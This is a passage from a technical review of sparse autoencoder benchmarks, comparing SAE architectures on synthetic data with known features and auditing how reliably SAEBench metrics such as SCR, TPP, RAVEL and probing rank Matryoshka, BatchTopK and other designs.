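Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on 200 million samples using five designs: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka with BatchTopK, and Matching Pursuit, which chooses its latents one at a time. L0 ranged from 15 to 45. For the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, a controller adjusted the sparsity penalty during training until L0 reached its target. This avoids the L0 mismatches that complicate the SAEBench comparison.

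Every SAE had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because SAEs for language models probably always have fewer latents than there are features, too. At this width, even a good SAE has to leave out most features, and some feature hedging is likely.

Each SAE takes less than 20 minutes to train on one data-centre graphics card, so they could train five with different random seeds at every L0. For most designs, the variation between seeds was too small to see on their charts. Chanin estimates that properly testing one change to an SAE on a language model can easily cost more than $1,000, because SAEBench's scores are much noisier.

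### Scoring directions and firings

The first quality score compares directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs so that their total similarity is as large as possible, and averages the similarities:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(M, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} \left|\cos(f_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of true feature $i$, $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, and $M$ is the number of latents. MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, although the score averages cosine similarities. The score is 1 if every latent points exactly along a different feature.

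The second score compares firings. It treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to its direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The benchmark reports the mean over all latents.

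Suppose 100 samples include 10 pigs and 30 other mammals, and an SAE has two latents. The mammal latent points exactly along the mammal direction, but absorption keeps it off for pigs. The pig latent fires on every pig and nothing else, and its direction has a similarity of 0.8 with the pig direction and 0.6 with the mammal direction. The MCC is the average of 1 and 0.8, or 0.9. The mammal latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 30/40, so its F1 is 0.86. The pig latent's F1 is 1, so the mean F1 is 0.93.

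If a second copy of the mammal latent replaces the pig latent, the mean F1 only falls to 0.86, because both copies can count as detectors of mammals. The MCC falls to 0.5, because one copy has to pair with the pig direction and has no similarity to it. An SAE therefore needs high scores on both metrics to show that its latents are accurate and distinct.

### Results by architecture

| Design | Explained variance | MCC and F1 | Dead latents |
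|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best on both | Many at low L0 |
| BatchTopK | In between | In between | More at an L0 of 15 |
| JumpReLU | Close to BatchTopK | Close to BatchTopK | Few |
| ReLU with L1 | Poor | Poor | Not a problem |
| Matching Pursuit | Best | Poor | None |

As in SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite reconstructing poorly. The evidence here is more direct because the scores compare latents with the true features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had almost the same F1 at an L0 of 20 and 25 and were close on the other measures. This supports the earlier suspicion that their ranking on language models depends more on the training recipe than on the activation rule.

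No design came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a supervised linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using labels that recorded when the feature was present. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974 and an accuracy of 99.98%, but accuracy is a poor measure for rare features, because a detector that never fires is 99.9% accurate for a feature that occurs in one sample out of 1,000.

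The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 may come from how the SAE and the probes are trained. The probes are trained on labels, while the SAE has none and learns its features by reducing reconstruction error. Missing information can't explain the gap, because both take the same 768 numbers as input. The form of the encoder need not be the cause either, since a latent that takes a dot product and applies a threshold is itself a linear probe.

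In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) reports that much of the gap can be closed without labels. He had Anthropic's language model Claude repeatedly propose and test changes to the Matryoshka SAE. The resulting SAE had an F1 of 0.97 and an MCC of 0.84, up from 0.78. One of the changes sorts the latents by how often they fire before applying the nested loss, so a common feature learned late in the dictionary moves into an early prefix. Another starts training with a higher L0 and gradually lowers it.

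These gains may not carry over to other data. Chanin suspects that Claude fitted the SAE too closely to this one artificial model. When he tried one of the main changes with the same setting on language models, it seemed to break the SAE.

The MCC of 0.84 is closer to the achievable limit than it looks. Chanin also trained a decoder with 4,096 directions on the true feature activations, without an encoder, and its MCC was only about 0.87, likely because of hedging. An SAE of this width trained mainly to reconstruct therefore probably cannot reach an MCC of 1.

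### Trading precision for recall

As L0 rises, recall improves and precision gets worse. The reason is easiest to see in a BatchTopK SAE, where a higher L0 means a lower threshold. Each latent then fires on weaker signals. Some of these are real but weak occurrences of its feature, and others are interference from features whose directions overlap with it. The invented numbers below are for a feature that is present in 100 samples:

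| Setting | Firings | Correct firings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low L0 | 70 | 69 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Middle L0 | 95 | 88 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| High L0 | 130 | 95 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

F1 is highest in the middle of the table, but the last row is better for catching every occurrence, and the first is better if each firing has to be reliable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that earlier studies found the same trade-off in language models.

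They used an L0 of 25 for most of their further experiments because it suited most of the designs. This is below the data's true L0 of 34, as one would expect for a dictionary with room for only a quarter of the features.

### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well and recovers badly

Most SAEs compute all their latents in one step. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It finds the latent whose decoder direction $d$ has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder:

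$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d \cdot r_t)\, d, \qquad r_0 = x$$

After $k$ steps, it has a code with at most $k$ active latents.

In principle, Matching Pursuit should handle overlapping features better than an encoder that computes all dot products at once. Suppose two decoder directions have a similarity of 0.6, and only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1. The encoder that computes both dot products at once gets 1 and 0.6, so the second latent may fire by mistake. Matching Pursuit selects the first latent and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing for the second.

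But this holds only if the SAE has learned the right directions, and in *SynthSAEBench* it hadn't. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit reconstructed better even though its MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs reconstructed less well.

They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits the overlap between features. Because it selects each latent to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, it can use directions that fit the sum of several overlapping features but don't correspond to any one of them. A simple linear encoder selects latents less precisely, so it gains less from learning such directions.

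Chanin's later experiments suggest the same conclusion. One of Claude's changes refines the latent activations after the first pass through the encoder. Refining them once gave the best results. Refining them more than three times raised the explained variance, but the latents no longer tracked the true features well.

However, a more flexible encoder doesn't always make an SAE worse. The design by Vafaii and colleagues, which computes its latents by repeated adjustment, scored far above BatchTopK and Matryoshka on RAVEL. But RAVEL only tests whether edits work, so that result doesn't show whether the design learned the right directions.

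### Where the ranking changes

Matryoshka's lead shrinks when L0 is very low. Its scores drop at an L0 of 15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to the dead latents mentioned earlier rather than to nesting itself. Their adapted auxiliary loss trains the dead latents in each prefix on that prefix's own error, which is much larger than the full dictionary's when the prefix has only 128 latents. Some latents remained dead despite this, so another design may be better for very sparse codes.

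The second exception concerns how much a feature's strength varies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of the strengths from 0.5 to 10, at an L0 of 25. At the high end, every design had a lower F1, because weak occurrences are hard to distinguish from interference. MCC improved, possibly because very strong occurrences make a feature's direction easier to find. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best MCC in this range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why, since these SAEs do poorly on the standard data.

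Part of the fall in F1 may be unavoidable. With an average strength below 5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the draws are negative, and the generator replaces these with zero. The feature still counts as present under the benchmark's definition, even though it adds nothing to the activation.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the overall frequency of the features, the strength and pattern of the correlations, and the depth of the trees, which they extended to six levels with two children per parent. Matryoshka kept its lead on both quality scores in these variations. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 and raised the explained variance of every design except Matryoshka, where dead latents seem to have interfered.

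### How far the data favour nesting

None of these variations removed the hierarchy, which Matryoshka SAEs are meant for. The data also suit nesting because the generator makes each parent feature at least as common as its children, so the parent's latent will tend to land in an earlier prefix than theirs. In a language model, a specific feature could be so much stronger than its parent that the SAE learns it first, and nesting would then give less protection.

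Some of Matryoshka's lead might also come from unequal tuning, since it had an auxiliary loss designed for it while BatchTopK used the standard one. That custom loss had most of its effect at the lowest L0 values, so the difference in tuning probably matters little at higher ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. Each of its features is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a language model. But a design that does well could still fail on a real model whose features are not single directions, or whose hierarchies are looser. The same data are more useful for checking other measurements, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which tests SAEBench's metrics on SAEs with known features.

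The benchmark's comparison leaves out gated, p-annealing and plain TopK SAEs. Omitting TopK is a serious gap because TopK did far better than Matryoshka on data without a hierarchy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the synthetic test with 3,200 independent features mentioned earlier. The data had 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features per sample, and the SAEs' target L0 was also 20. A feature counted as recovered if its similarity to some latent was above 0.8.

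| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | About 0.1% | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

When some features were more frequent than others, all four designs mainly found the most common ones. Matryoshka recovered slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common. Nesting gave no clear advantage in this setting, where there were no general features to protect.

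Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did so well because its fixed number of latents per sample leaves less room for alternative solutions. The data also suit a fixed number, since the number of features present in a sample is rarely far from 20. In an appendix, they treat TopK's lead as an artefact of the simple setup, and on language models TopK has no comparable advantage.

Their data are also much more crowded than those in *SynthSAEBench*, with one active feature for every 5 dimensions instead of one for every 23. By the formula above, the nearest directions overlap about two and a half times as much. The two sets of experiments therefore differ in more than the hierarchy. The *SynthSAEBench* generator can switch off its trees, and training all the designs on that data would show how much of Matryoshka's lead depends on the hierarchy.

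## How far the rankings can be trusted

Matryoshka SAEs came first on five SAEBench metrics: absorption, one-latent probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin audited the last four, along with automated interpretability, and he advises against using SCR or TPP to compare SAEs. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench's absorption test, left that test out because it is meant to diagnose a single fault, not to measure overall quality.

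If he is right, two of the five wins count for little and a third comes from a metric that nobody has audited in this way. However, the evidence against SCR is more mixed than the advice suggests. Matryoshka's lead on RAVEL looks weaker than the audit alone suggests, because newer results only partly reproduce it.

### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin took a public JumpReLU SAE from the first Gemma Scope, with 65k latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and ran each test on it five times with different random seeds. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in its scores came from the test. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated the smallest difference that would be reliable at the 95% level when two SAEs are each scored once:

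$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \, \sqrt{2} \, s \approx 3.93 \, s$$

The threshold includes $\sqrt{2}$ because both scores are noisy. The factor $t$ is about 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. For SCR with 10 latents deleted, $s$ was 0.008, so the scores of two SAEs need to differ by at least 0.031. The threshold was 0.035 for one-latent probing and 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents deleted.

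Scoring each SAE with five seeds and comparing the averages lowers the threshold to about $1.5s$ by the same reasoning, or 0.012 for SCR. (The audit gives roughly $1.0s$, which is presumably a slip.)

The thresholds depend on the SAE as well as the metric. Chanin repeated the exercise on three other public SAEs and says the spread varies by up to about a factor of two. But his figures for TPP with 50 deletions vary more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.021 on the 65k Gemma SAE and 0.003 on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. Using the smaller standard deviation would lower the threshold from 0.083 to about 0.012.

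SAEBench's margin of 30–40% on SCR is well above the noise threshold of about 0.03. The SAE in Chanin's test scored 0.263 with 20 deletions, so even a relative lead of 30% would be about 0.08.

Exact gaps for the other metrics come from a newer set of SAEs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on up to 500 million tokens of web text and scored them with SAEBench. They were studying how much data SAEs need, so they had no new architecture to promote. The table gives Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B after the full 500 million tokens. The SCR and TPP thresholds were calculated by applying Chanin's formula to his results for 20 deletions.

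| Metric | Smallest reliable difference | 65k, L0 of 80 | 65k, L0 of 160 | 16k, L0 of 80 | 16k, L0 of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-latent probing | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.081 |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 |
| SCR | 0.03 | 0.172 | 0.150 | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| TPP | 0.06 | 0.072 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.117 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | −0.011 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

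Matryoshka's SCR lead is three to six times the threshold in every column. Its TPP lead is also above the threshold in every column, though only narrowly at 65k. Its lead on one-latent probing falls slightly below the threshold in one column, but Matryoshka is ahead in all four, which would be somewhat unlikely if the designs were equal.

RAVEL is the exception among Matryoshka's claimed wins. BatchTopK scored higher than Matryoshka at a dictionary width of 16k. At 65k, Matryoshka's lead had nearly disappeared at an L0 of 160, where JumpReLU was slightly ahead of both. Vafaii and colleagues had already found BatchTopK ahead at larger L0. The RAVEL threshold is also optimistic, since Chanin's results for the 16k Gemma SAE would put it at about 0.012. So Matryoshka's advantage on RAVEL seems real only for wide dictionaries with a low L0, if at all.

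Each entry in the table compares a single pair of trained SAEs. Chanin's thresholds account for random variation in scoring an SAE but not in training it.

### Training the same design again

Chanin trained two sets of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and scored them at regular checkpoints to see how the amount of training affects the results. The first set had two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with $k = 50$ and $k = 100$ for each design. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as in SAEBench.

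One analysis compared the spread between four SAEs' scores on each metric with the variation in a single SAE's score between checkpoints. The ratio of spread to variation was 14 for squared error, 4.2 for one-latent probing, at least 3.5 for SCR with up to 20 deletions, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. For TPP with 10 deletions it was below 2, so a single checkpoint could easily give the wrong order.

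These ratios don't isolate the effect of architecture, because two of the four SAEs had twice the L0 of the others. A metric that responds strongly to L0 would get a high ratio even if it couldn't distinguish Matryoshka from BatchTopK.

Chanin also measured how closely the metrics agreed on the order of the four SAEs, using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$. A $\rho$ of 1 means two metrics give the same order, −1 means they give opposite orders, and values around 0 mean the orders are unrelated. The average over all pairs of metrics was 0.44, a moderate level of agreement. Many of those pairs were versions of the same test with a different number of latents, so agreement between different tests may be lower.

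The second set was harder to rank. Its four Matryoshka SAE variants differed only in how many prefix lengths, from one to four, were drawn at random for each training step. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds, for 300 million tokens. The average correlation between metrics fell to 0.08, and one-latent and ten-latent probing ranked the variants in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4.

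With three seeds per variant, he could split the variation in each metric into the part due to the variant, the part due to the training seed, and the part due to the choice of checkpoint:

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| One-latent probing, 113 tasks | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| TPP, 10 deletions | 10% | 13% | 77% |
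| SCR, 10 deletions | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| One-latent probing, SAEBench version | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics had a share above 20%: three measures of reconstruction, the share of live latents, RAVEL, and two versions of the 113-task probing test. That test, a later addition to SAEBench, covers far more datasets and tunes its classifiers more carefully. It was the most reliable of the concept metrics Chanin examined.

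On nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR and TPP with 10 deletions, each of the three seeds had a different best variant. This count proves little, because if the best of the four variants were random for each seed, all three seeds would have different winners 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 metrics. Chanin says the count is only an illustration, and the variance shares are the better evidence.

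Repeated training runs matter most when comparing versions of the same design. In the Matryoshka paper, for instance, three prefixes did worse than five on SCR, but a difference like that should be checked over several runs before anyone uses it to choose the number of prefixes. The results for balanced Matryoshka SAEs are more reliable because they come from ten seeds per setting.

### Latents that differ between runs

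A design's average score can also be stable while its individual latents change. Ghosh and colleagues matched the latents of SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with those of SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity above 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE.

| Language model | ReLU latents shared | BatchTopK latents shared |
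|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | 32% | 15% |

Many metrics were already close to their final values at 50 million tokens, although most latents had no close match. Anyone studying a particular latent therefore needs to check that it reappears, whichever architecture they use.

The table seems to favour ReLU, which came last on most of SAEBench, but this may be because the SAEs being compared started from the same random weights. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the matching latents have the same position in both dictionaries, such as number 2,782 in each. With thousands of latents, that is very unlikely unless the two SAEs shared their starting weights. If they did, a ReLU latent that died early would hardly move from its starting point and would match its dead counterpart in the other SAE, while BatchTopK's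 auxiliary loss keeps changing its dead latents. A fairer comparison would use different starting weights and leave out dead latents.

### Whether better dictionaries score higher

A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin built versions of probing, SCR and TPP for the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. He scored 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0 values each, and compared the resulting rankings with the SAEs' true quality, measured by MCC.

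| Metric | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| One-latent probing, single features | 0.70 |
| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.65 |
| SCR, 50 deletions | −0.31 |
| SCR, 500 deletions | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 deletions | −0.03 |
| TPP, 100 deletions | 0.46 |
| TPP, 500 deletions | 0.60 |

TPP with 10 deletions had no relation to MCC, and its correlation with the other quality score, F1, was −0.69. SCR with 10 deletions did reasonably well by comparison, but when Chanin used it to score a perfect dictionary, made from the true feature directions and their true activations, the dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

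The perfect dictionary may score poorly because the test deletes a fixed number of latents. If the unwanted cue is a single feature, one latent in that dictionary carries all of it. The test still deletes ten latents, and the other nine represent real features that the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the cue over ten latents loses fewer useful features. If this is the cause, SCR penalises a dictionary for isolating a concept in one latent, which is roughly the opposite of what the metric is meant to do.

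SAEBench's main results come from deleting 20 latents, while the audit treats 10 as the standard setting. In a subset of 15 artificial SAEs, the correlation between SCR and MCC was still positive at 20 deletions but negative at 50. SAEBench includes 50 in the range when it cites similar trends from 5 to 50 deletions as a sign that its results are robust. The artificial results may not carry over directly to language models, because an unwanted cue in the artificial data consists of only one or two features. Gender in a language model probably involves many more latents, so 50 deletions may be far less excessive there.

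Chanin also tried three variations of the artificial data, and the correlation for SCR with 10 deletions ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. He considers this swing too large to be noise, but each variation had only five trained SAEs. Correlations between unrelated orderings of five items have a standard deviation of 0.5, so swings of this size aren't very surprising.

TPP looked better on the same variations, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.77 at 10 deletions. This weakens the case against TPP but doesn't overturn it, because the correlations include three deliberately broken SAEs and the perfect dictionary, which should be easy to rank.

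SCR and TPP also detect a fault that other metrics miss. Chanin took the 16k Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so each latent kept its activations but had another latent's direction. He made a second broken SAE from random weights and set its firing threshold to give the same L0.

| SAE | Five-latent probing | Automated interpretability | SCR, 10 deletions | TPP, 10 deletions | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
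| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

The shuffle didn't change the scores for probing and automated interpretability, because both use only the activations. They can't show whether feature hedging has mixed parts of other features into a latent's decoder direction. Scores on SCR, TPP and RAVEL all collapsed. If researchers dropped SCR and TPP, as Chanin recommends, RAVEL would be the only one of these five tests left that depends on the decoder, and SAEBench's version of it works only on Gemma.

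### Scores that fall during training

Chanin's other main argument against SCR is that an SAE's score can fall as it trains. With 20 deletions, the scores of his two BatchTopK SAEs fell by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion tokens, while the score of the Matryoshka SAE with $k = 50$ rose slightly. He takes a falling score as a sign that the metric responds to something other than quality, since training should improve an SAE.

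The experiments by Ghosh and colleagues show a similar pattern on Gemma 2 2B. These are the SCR scores, with 20 deletions, for 65k dictionaries trained on randomly sampled activations:

| Design | L0 of 80, 5M tokens | L0 of 80, 500M tokens | L0 of 160, 5M tokens | L0 of 160, 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.399 | 0.433 | 0.368 | 0.352 |
| BatchTopK | 0.330 | 0.261 | 0.337 | 0.202 |
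| JumpReLU | 0.369 | 0.255 | 0.379 | 0.231 |

After 5 million tokens the three designs were fairly close, with JumpReLU slightly ahead at an L0 of 160. Matryoshka led at 500 million tokens mostly because the other two got worse. At 16k latents its lead also grew with training, but mainly because Matryoshka improved.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries may really get worse at isolating concepts, or SCR may only make it look that way. Training lowers the reconstruction error at a fixed L0, but that doesn't guarantee that a concept stays in few latents, and absorption would spread it over more. SAEBench's first results had already shown absorption increasing with training time. The absorption scores of Ghosh and colleagues at an L0 of 80 (where 1 means no absorption) show the same for BatchTopK, which fell from 0.90 to 0.75, and JumpReLU, which fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Matryoshka improved from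 0.93 to 0.98.

This explanation works less well at an L0 of 160, where BatchTopK's absorption score improved from 0.91 to 0.92 but its SCR score fell by 0.135. Absorption of first letters may not track absorption of gender or sentiment, or SCR may have the fault that Chanin suspects. Either way, a drop in score during training doesn't by itself disqualify a metric meant to detect a side effect of training.

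### Other language models

Most of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from Gemma 2 2B. They show no SCR advantage on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model's weaker representations of the tested concepts. If they are right, the advantage should appear on other large models.

It does on Qwen3-8B, which has about 50 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M. The table gives Ghosh and colleagues' results for 65k dictionaries and 500 million tokens. The first three designs had a target L0 of 80. ReLU SAEs have no target, so the table uses the sparsest one for each model.

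| Language model | Design | L0 reached | Absorption (1 is best) | SCR | TPP | One-latent probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Matryoshka | 86 | 0.974 | 0.372 | 0.314 | 0.705 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 87 | 0.880 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-8B | JumpReLU | 88 | 0.833 | 0.206 | 0.132 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 112 | 0.394 | 0.086 | 0.211 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 279 | 0.950 | −0.154 | 0.228 | 0.706 |
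| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 268 | 0.782 | −0.061 | 0.224 | 0.684 |
| Pythia-160M | JumpReLU | 322 | 0.737 | 0.162 | 0.191 | 0.700 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 408 | 0.288 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.731 |

On Qwen3-8B, Matryoshka has a large lead on SCR and smaller ones on TPP and absorption. It still led on SCR at a target L0 of 160, scoring 0.323 against 0.158 for JumpReLU and −0.012 for BatchTopK. It does not lead on probing. The ReLU SAE in the table matches it there, and another ReLU SAE with an L0 of 216 reached 0.736, higher than any Matryoshka SAE trained on the full data. This resembles ReLU's lead at high L0 on Gemma.

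The Pythia rows are much harder to interpret because the SAEs far exceeded their L0 targets. Those with a target of 80 ended up between 268 and 322, and those with a target of 160 ended up between 362 and 410. Matryoshka's advantages often disappear at such L0 values even on Gemma, so these runs can't separate the effect of a small model from that of a high L0.

The 16k dictionaries came closer to their target L0 of 80, reaching between 118 and 138, which is within the range where Matryoshka does well on Gemma. Matryoshka still scored −0.187 on SCR, about the same as BatchTopK's −0.184, while JumpReLU scored 0.204. This supports SAEBench's finding that Matryoshka's advantage is missing on Pythia. A negative score means that deleting the latents made the classifier less accurate on the balanced data, so for Matryoshka and BatchTopK the test removed more useful information than bias.

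The absorption ranking is the most consistent across language models. At 65k latents, Matryoshka leads clearly on all three, including Pythia, even though a model that small might represent spelling poorly. Its lead is less secure at 16k latents, where JumpReLU had the best absorption score on Pythia at a target L0 of 160 (0.967, compared with 0.904 for Matryoshka).

Unlearning scores are available only for Gemma, where Matryoshka did worse than both BatchTopK and JumpReLU at each width and L0 target. But the scores are erratic (the ReLU score jumped from 0.030 to 0.188 when L0 rose from 107 to 220), so a single run is weak evidence of how good a design is.

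### Trained probes and random features

Even in a reliable ranking, the best SAE may still not beat a simpler method. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* summarises several studies in which SAEs didn't. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression when examples were scarce, labels were noisy, or the test data differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues found that steering a model with SAE latents worked less well than prompting it or steering it with the difference between its average activations on two kinds of text. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported similar results for a safety-related probing task.

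A better architecture is unlikely to close the gap in probing. BatchTopK and Matryoshka nearly tied when Vafaii and colleagues compared them on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. The choice of design seems to matter more on RAVEL, where the encoder-free design by Vafaii and colleagues came within about 0.04 of the supervised method, which learns its own directions for the task. No other SAE design in these comparisons has come as close to a supervised baseline, but this one takes much longer to train.

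Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. They kept those tasks so that the benchmark would cover a wide range of abilities, and they describe probing and absorption as diagnostic. This defence is reasonable, because logistic regression needs labelled examples to find a concept, whereas an SAE is trained without labels. One-latent probing tests whether the SAE still learned a single latent for the concept, and an SAE can do well on that test without being the best classifier. But someone who already has labels and only wants a classifier is better off training a probe.

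Random baselines are a more serious challenge because they need no labels either. According to Chanin's summary, Korznikov and colleagues found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Chanin's random SAE did much worse than the trained one on all the tests in the earlier table. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Chanin randomised all the weights and adjusted only the firing threshold, whereas a baseline that fixes some parts at random and trains the rest could adapt to its random directions.

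Chanin's control shows how high an SAE can score without learning any features. On five-latent probing, where guessing would score 0.5, random weights scored 0.744 and the trained SAE scored 0.858, so training added only 0.114. On automated interpretability, random weights scored 0.694, about what a judge would get by always answering that the latent doesn't fire. Most of the differences between architectures on these two metrics are a few hundredths, which is small even compared with the gain from training.
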